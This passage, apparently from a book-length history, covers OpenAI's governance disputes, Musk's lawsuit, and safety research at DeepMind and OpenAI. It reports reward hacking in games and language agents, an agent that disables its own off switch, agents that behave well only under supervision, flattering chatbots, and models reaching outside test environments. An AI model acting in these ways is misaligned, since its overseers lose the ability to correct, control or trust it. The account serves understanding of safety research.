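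On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this frightened them. He had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They had founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", they argued, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they hoped for a financial return within two or three years.

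Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Musk left the board in February 2018. He had told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail, and had come to think that only his car company, Tesla, could pay for a serious rival to Google.

Founders rarely write to one another so frankly, and these emails are better evidence of their motives than anything they said later. Sutskever and Brockman took the danger of concentrated power seriously enough to risk losing their main donor. The emails also show that ambition and money shaped the founders' decisions, even though they sincerely believed they were protecting humanity.

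Donations could not pay for the computers, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a limit on returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. A limit that high would matter only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but the founders expected AGI to make it so. The non-profit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of its members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute closely in 2011, was one of the directors.

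On paper these terms were stronger than DeepMind's. They were public, and they gave directors with no financial interest the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever voted to remove him. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, by then its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

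The crisis was an imperfect test of the structure, because the board never said that it had acted over a specific danger and explained itself so poorly that few employees could take its side. But it did show how much power the scientists had. DeepMind's founders had tried to restrain Google by threatening to leave with their scientists, whereas OpenAI's scientists threatened to leave in opposition to the board that was supposed to protect humanity's interests. Many of them owned stakes that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

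OpenAI then proposed to end the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's board and received about 26% of its shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns. Under the 2019 terms, nearly all the wealth from a successful AGI would have gone to the non-profit, but now most of it would go to other shareholders.

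OpenAI argues that it had no choice but to change its structure, because building advanced AI took far more capital than an ordinary non-profit could sustain (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). This is probably true if OpenAI had to be among the first to build AGI. But the founders could have dropped that aim and kept the charity, working on safety or publishing research at a smaller scale. Instead, they kept the aim and changed the structure whenever the two conflicted.

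### Musk's lawsuit and the verdict of 2026

According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he funded and enriched themselves. He sought a very large sum in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to the company's for-profit status. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

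At the trial, which began in Oakland in late April 2026, Musk testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google. He took the opposite of Google to be "an open-source non-profit", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He also said that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he then had to acknowledge that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. Quartz (2026) reports that he would have accepted a small commercial subsidiary at OpenAI "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had lost a struggle for power and sued out of "sour grapes".

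The old emails do not fully support either side. They show that Musk was worried about AI, but also that the non-profit was Altman's idea. In November 2015 Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better, and in 2017 he sought majority ownership of a commercial OpenAI. When Altman sent him the draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. He complained of a "bait and switch" only in October 2022, after reading that the company was worth $20 billion. Altman's blog posts make it hard to believe that he invented the danger to raise money, but they can't show what mattered most to him ten years later, when the company he ran was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

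The jury did not have to settle any of this, because on 18 May its nine members decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that any harm he could claim occurred before the cut-off dates for his three counts, which The American Bazaar gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Schrager points out in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case.

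Nobody has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach or whether Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict also leaves open OpenAI's claim, reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), that his donations came without conditions. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be hard because the deadline for his suit was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

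The decision leaves the 2025 structure in place, and it shows that a donor who waits too long can do little to hold a charity to its founding purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed because they have a continuing duty to supervise the foundation, and in 2025 they got OpenAI to keep the foundation in control. Nobody outside Google ever had that kind of authority over the promises made to DeepMind. But the attorneys general answer to voters in two states, and they have not yet had to decide whether to use their authority against a company that says AGI is close.

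## Safety research inside the two companies

While the founders' arrangements for controlling DeepMind and OpenAI were weakening, both companies were paying researchers to work on alignment, a problem that a board could not solve. Most of the first researchers came from the circle of people already worried about AI risk.

### The first safety teams

By November 2016 DeepMind had an AI safety group, though it is unclear when the group began. Business Insider India's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) named three recruits. Viktoriya Krakovna, a statistician, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, with DeepMind's investor Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark. Jan Leike was also a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Pedro Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from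 Cambridge.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in about July 2016. A year later he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, out of about 55 staff, with a third person due to start within weeks. Most of his colleagues thought the dangers worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. OpenAI's general view, he said, was that people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that they would then be better able to build safety into the final system.

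Karnofsky was by then running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that accepted a version of this argument. OpenAI had approached it about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general work, most of which was on advancing AI, and Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board and a share in overseeing safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned that laboratories with top researchers would be essential for making safety research possible and giving it legitimacy. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

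Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It consulted other laboratories and safety groups before deciding on the grant, but the circle was so small that few people could give an impartial opinion.

### Problems that researchers could test

The companies also needed research that machine-learning specialists would think worth doing. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) recalled watching researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI repeatedly insist that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

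Amodei was unhappy with both sides. He told Wiblin that the advocates discussed AGI so abstractly that he found little to act on, while mainstream researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators. He had seen a more ordinary problem in his work on speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech would recognize American speakers perfectly but do terribly with British or Indian speakers, without any warning that it was failing.

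Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, therefore wrote about "accidents", meaning harm that a system does because its designers gave it the wrong objective or trained it badly. They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone.
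- Reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward by seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
- Limited oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
- Unsafe exploration. The robot has to experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings. What the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

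Reward hacking is the paperclip problem on a small scale. OpenAI soon had a real example, when its researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a small lagoon full of targets, scoring points without finishing the race. A researcher could find this interesting without believing in superintelligence.

Amodei and his co-authors chose this framing deliberately, writing that a productive discussion of accidents didn't require extreme scenarios, which could make it too speculative. According to Axios (2017), Amodei told Wired that it was saner to study the "relatively mundane things that go wrong" than to warn of a problem 50 years away. The approach seems to have worked, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as a commonly cited taxonomy. But it also made the connection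 to AGI easy to miss. Some readers told Amodei that his research was just machine learning, and he accepted that it might have little to do with the safety of later systems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is weak evidence for the influence of DeepMind and OpenAI, because only one author, John Schulman, was at OpenAI and none worked at DeepMind. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain when they wrote it, and Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were at universities. Amodei and Christiano then moved to OpenAI, so the company was partly recruiting people who had already found a way to make the subject respectable.

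### Learning from people's choices

OpenAI's founders had set it up as a counterweight to DeepMind, but the two companies' safety teams worked together. Three researchers from each company, including Legg, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They wanted a way to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula.

In reinforcement learning a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Programmers can easily write a reward for winning at chess, but not for scrambling an egg. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the researchers' method learns the reward from human judgements:

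1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain the choices people have made so far.
4. The agent trains on the predicted rewards. Its behaviour changes, which provides new clips for people to compare.

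The reward predictor gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P(first preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that the person chooses the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with the ratings of two chess players. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises the predicted reward for what happens in that clip and lowers it for the first. This correction is nearly three times as strong as the small one made if the person chooses the first clip. If the totals moved to 1.4 and 1.6, the probability for the first clip would fall to 45%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers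 at random, which would lower the original 73% to 71%.

In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but for most of the other tests they used contractors who knew nothing about the method. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave almost the same performance as training on the true reward.

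Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard training method because people rewarded progress towards overtaking before the agent could overtake. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The method was cheap, though. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

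Other researchers had already trained programs on human comparisons. The new work made this practical for large neural networks, with people judging less than 1% of what the agent did.

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also described an agent playing Pong that learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win, after people stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent kept reaching situations that nobody had judged, and the predictor could overestimate the reward for them. The method therefore replaces a reward written by a programmer with one predicted by a neural network, which can also be wrong. People can correct the network's mistakes only where they see the behaviour and understand it.

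### Small worlds with a hidden score

Later in 2017 DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests that anyone could run. Legg was again a co-author. The tests are simple games on grids of at most ten squares by ten, and they cover eight problems, including side effects, reward hacking and shutdown. The agent sees a reward for its task, while the researchers also keep a hidden score for what they actually want. For four of the problems the two differ, so an agent can do well on the reward and badly on the hidden score.

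One game tests whether an agent will let people switch it off. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for each step. On the way it has to cross a square that stops it half the time, and once stopped it keeps losing points until the game ends after 100 steps. An agent that walks straight through finishes with around 40 or −100 points, an average of about −30. It can avoid being stopped by taking a few extra steps to press a button that disables the off switch. An agent that maximises its reward will learn to press the button, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist anyone trying to switch it off. The hidden score counts only games without an interruption, so the extra steps to the button lower it.

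In another game, the agent can take a shortcut, but it loses points for doing so only when a supervisor is present. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that a system might behave well only while it had to, and the game is a small, testable version of that problem.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this because neither program was designed to handle these problems. The experiment showed that ordinary training does not guarantee safe behaviour, but it couldn't show how hard the problems would be to solve.

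Researchers elsewhere were still using these games nine years later. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao, who work at universities in Istanbul and California, turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. All four models preferred the supervisor game's shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 28 points on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap grew.

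These tests were harsh because the prompts did not state the goal or which behaviour was unsafe. In the boat-racing game, one model's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when its prompt included an instruction to complete laps, though another model reached 48 without that instruction. Good scores could also be misleading. One model did almost perfectly on the off-switch game, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to pick up.

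### From safety research to product

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that his work might speed up AI progress "a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor. Learning from human preferences later became very important commercially. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to continue text, and the model often failed to follow instructions. OpenAI had people judge the model's responses and trained it to produce the kind they preferred. Fortune (2022) reported that the result, InstructGPT, was so much better behaved that OpenAI made it the default for all its customers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same method.

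Safety researchers had thus helped make chatbots worth selling, since a model that ignores instructions or insults people is hard to turn into a product. The same people also worked on making the models more capable. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Christiano, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. The commercial use was foreseeable, since Amodei's 2017 examples of goals too complex to program included holding a conversation and being a good personal assistant.

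Amodei had a reply to this objection before InstructGPT existed. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that the research most valuable for safety also has substantial value for solving current problems. If he was right, a safety team that avoided anything commercially useful would have to avoid its best work. Defenders of the method can add that earlier researchers had already developed the basic idea, so another company would probably have applied it to language models if OpenAI had not. Without the method, companies might have released models that behaved worse.

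This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much time the world lost. Somebody else might have applied the method years later, and those years would have mattered to anyone who wanted more safety research before AI became a large business. The safety benefit was also limited. Leike told Fortune that InstructGPT still sometimes produced toxic or false text, and that people could easily misuse it because it followed instructions so well. Çağatan and Zhao cite the tendency of later OpenAI chatbots to flatter users as a sign that reward hacking persists. People like agreement, so a model that learns from their choices can learn to agree with them when they are wrong. The method made models somewhat safer, but the gain in usefulness is much easier to see.

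### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on a harder version of the problem, which was how people could keep control of systems much smarter than themselves. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) described the team, which Sutskever led with Leike, formerly of DeepMind. They thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

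OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a large commitment in 2023, but the promised amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the company's computing power quadrupled every year, the entire commitment would equal less than 0.1% of its total by 2027.

Leike planned to have AI do much of the alignment research. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he did not want to produce models capable of AI research but expected them to come anyway. When they did, he wanted to use them for alignment at least as much as for making AI more capable. Like Altman's case for founding OpenAI, his plan assumes that nobody will stop the technology. It would also require people to judge alignment research done by systems that might not be aligned themselves, which is difficult.

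The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised. Five people familiar with the team's work backed Leike's account and said the shortages had worsened after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. By August, at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

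OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). A reasonable argument for this is that people who build a model can apply safety methods earlier than a separate team can. But integration also makes a company's safety effort harder to measure. Outsiders could check whether one team had received a fifth of the computing power, but it is hard to tell how much of an ordinary research department's time goes to safety.

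### Safety work in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind's safety researchers now spend much of their time on ways to monitor and understand capable systems. Google DeepMind (2025) describes monitors that should reject an action, or flag it for review, whenever they can't tell whether it is safe. The company also does a lot of interpretability research to explain what happens inside a model. In a method called MONA, developers train a system only on the near-term results of its actions and rely on an overseer's approval to judge whether each action is good in the long run. This is meant to stop the system from learning long-term plans that people can't understand. Legg leads the company's AGI Safety Council.

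In 2026 Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who lead safety research at DeepMind, argued in an essay for the DeepMind Institute that developers must keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. The institute publishes such essays as their authors' views, not Google's, so the essay does not commit the company to anything.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work again. In July 2026 it put safety and research under one vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

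OpenAI still publishes safety work. Its *Safety* newsroom page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads that it announced in November 2026. The page also covers violence prevention and protections for teenagers. These are worthwhile, but they show that a company can do a lot under the heading of safety without working on AI risk.

### The companies' share of the field

In 2019 the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers, of which 9 (0.3%) were about AI safety. In 2026, before NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers, of which 999 (8.3%) were about AI safety. A language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, and the boundary of the field is unclear, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a 25-fold increase in the share of safety papers.

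DeepMind and OpenAI produced only a small part of this work. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers published over the eight years, and researchers from OpenAI on 74. Together, the two companies account for at most about 8% of the total. Researchers from Anthropic, Amodei's later company, appear on 51. The companies publish much of their safety work on their own websites, so these figures may understate their contribution.

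Staff numbers give a similar picture. In 2025 around 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at organisations known for it. By a rough grouping, their employers were:

| Type of institution | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|
| Companies building leading AI models | 90 |
| Universities | 130 |
| Government bodies | 50 |
| Non-profits, smaller companies and others | 350 |

Of the 90, about 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These estimates come mostly from public websites and miss many people who work on safety in university departments or in China.

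The companies' share is small today, but they could still have been influential when the field was smaller. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to an established safety organisation or funder, a group that includes the two companies. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did. Most of the newcomers work elsewhere. The share of safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, after ChatGPT gave researchers a widely used system to worry about and study.

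The companies' influence is easier to see in what the newcomers study. The second-largest topic, after interpretability, is how to train models to behave as people intend, with 457 papers. Work by Christiano, Leike and their colleagues in 2017 is one of the main starting points for this research.

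## The founders as witnesses to the public and to governments

Few people outside the field read alignment papers, so the founders used open letters, testimony and private meetings to urge the public and governments to take AI risk seriously. People listened to them largely because they ran the companies building the technology.

Legg and Sutskever had built leading AI systems and could see systems that nobody outside their companies had seen. Sceptics therefore couldn't dismiss their warnings for lack of experience, as they could with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But listeners can ask why the founders keep building AI if they believe their own warnings. The founders usually reply that somebody will build AGI anyway. Cynics may decide instead that the warnings are good for business, because saying a product could end the world also makes it sound very powerful.

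### From an open letter to the Senate

In January 2015 Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed an open letter on AI organised by the Future of Life Institute. The other signatories included Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts. They wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, but that researchers had to learn how to keep it safe and under control. They called for research and attached twelve pages of suggested topics. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it announced grants to 37 research teams. Hawking and Musk were far better known than DeepMind's founders, whose names probably meant more to other researchers than to the public.

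By 2023 ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and on 16 May he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 line calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", which was far less specific than what he had said in 2015, when he had no AI company to defend.

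His proposals were bolder than his description of the danger. He wanted a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also asked for independent audits and for safety tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. Congress did not create the agency. In October President Biden signed an executive order that included a requirement to share information with the government. Tech groups threatened to challenge it, according to the Washington news site NOTUS, and Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office.

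### The statement on extinction

Two weeks after the hearing, several founders signed a blunter warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They include all three of DeepMind's founders, as well as Altman, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba of OpenAI.

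The signatories of the May statement asked for no specific action. In March, Musk had signed another Future of Life Institute letter, which called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, but Altman and Hassabis had not. The organisers of the May statement kept it short because they wanted to show how many experts were worried. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a forum for effective altruists, they said they hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric.

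By that measure the statement worked. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded by assuring people that his government was looking at the risk very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement in full to the European Parliament and attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, but the founders' names drew attention to the companies, which often interested the press more, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Their names also brought suspicion, and some commentators wondered whether the companies were seeking publicity or rules that suited them.

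An effect on public opinion is much harder to find. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Reuters and Ipsos had finished that poll on 15 May, the day before Altman testified, so the respondents held that view before either his testimony or the statement. YouGov asked a narrower question and found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI could end the human race, compared with 43% in mid-2025. Other events in those two years may also have affected opinion, but the founders' warnings do not seem to have caused a lasting rise in concern.

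Critics also complained that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments varied what people read about AI, so they don't show whether a founder is more persuasive than a professor.

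### Bletchley Park

The founders' access to government mattered most in Britain. On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement appeared, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In June Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research.

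In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Altman, Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk all came, and Sunak interviewed Musk on stage afterwards. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models, and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to let governments test theirs before release.

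The companies were slow to keep this promise. Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given the British institute access to their models before release, though DeepMind had given it some. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Neither institute could block a release, but governments now had their own staff testing models before release.

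This is probably the best example of the founders influencing a government. Only the companies could offer access to their models, and Sunak would have found it easier to ignore a warning from a philosopher than one from the head of Britain's most famous AI company. Still, ChatGPT had already alarmed officials, and outside advocates were also urging them to act, so the government might have set up some kind of institute even without the Downing Street meeting.

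### Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 Hassabis told his Stanford audience, according to McDowell, that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with them. On 14 July he published a plan. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and which oversees stockbrokers under federal supervision. The plan would work as follows:

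1. The body sets a list of benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough on them counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. Developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.
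3. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The AI companies would provide most of the body's funding, and at first it would consult them about the tests. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Smaller companies and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier.

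The voluntary stage added little to existing policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had set a period of 90 days, which the White House dropped after industry complained of overregulation. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) gives the final period as 30 days and quotes Politico, which called the change the industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight. The new elements in Hassabis's proposal were a specialised body to do the testing, a route to compulsory tests and the option of a slowdown.

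His rivals liked the plan. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed it. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar and usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Amodei went further and proposed a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared to the Federal Aviation Administration.

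Much of the criticism was about FINRA itself. Kahn cites a consulting firm's review of FINRA's first year with the power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerages. FINRA had labelled none, while the consultants found at least 13 that deserved it. An AI body that depended on the companies' money might be just as lenient. Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory. A developer could also avoid the tests by using a model only inside the company, and they would not cover a model that a government built for its armed forces.

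Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Hassabis had no plan for a model that turned out to be dangerous. This is a little unfair, because a compulsory test would keep a failing model off the American market, but Hassabis did not explain how the body would enforce a slowdown. Soares also disliked the remark that "even the experts disagree", since the experts disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Legg had given a similar range in 2011. Hassabis wrote of keeping control of systems that improve themselves, but did not mention extinction, which he had done in 2023. A reader who did not already know the argument for AI risk would not have learned it from his essay.

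For a few weeks the plan seemed likely to succeed. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal and that the White House was reviewing it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy were already discussing how to design the regulator well. Officials circulated a draft order, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that it had gone no further.

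### The DeepMind Institute and the White House accord

Hassabis's essay appeared again on 16 September, when researchers at Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. Its directors are Legg, who is also managing editor, Hassabis, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute aims to make academic research on AGI accessible to the public and to show a range of views. The directors named loss of control over future self-improving systems among their concerns. The institute's first essays also covered economic policy and what a good society with AGI might look like.

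The most specific request came from Shah and Dragan, in their essay on keeping models' reasoning readable. They suggested that regulators could limit how much computing a model does in sequence without leaving a readable trace, or require developers to prove that less transparent systems are just as easy to monitor. They also criticised OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a worrying decline in transparency, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Shah and Dragan are well qualified to make this criticism, and although they work for Google, an OpenAI competitor, their proposed rules would apply to Google too.

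Legg used the launch of the DeepMind Institute to say that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety. Amodei had just called on the industry to slow the release of frontier models without pausing development. Legg told the Financial Times that the idea was "worth considering", according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. He also rejected Brockman's claim, made after Astra's release, that AGI had already arrived. A founder who only wanted to advertise would have little reason to play down what the latest AI could do, though Legg may have had one because Astra was a rival's product.

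Two weeks later the US government settled for something weaker than Hassabis had proposed. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Pichai for Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

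The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but nobody outside the industry has to approve a model before its release. The accord was in large part a response to recent accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and the companies now promised to prevent this. On the day of the signing, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

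### Interest, credibility and lobbying

People tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

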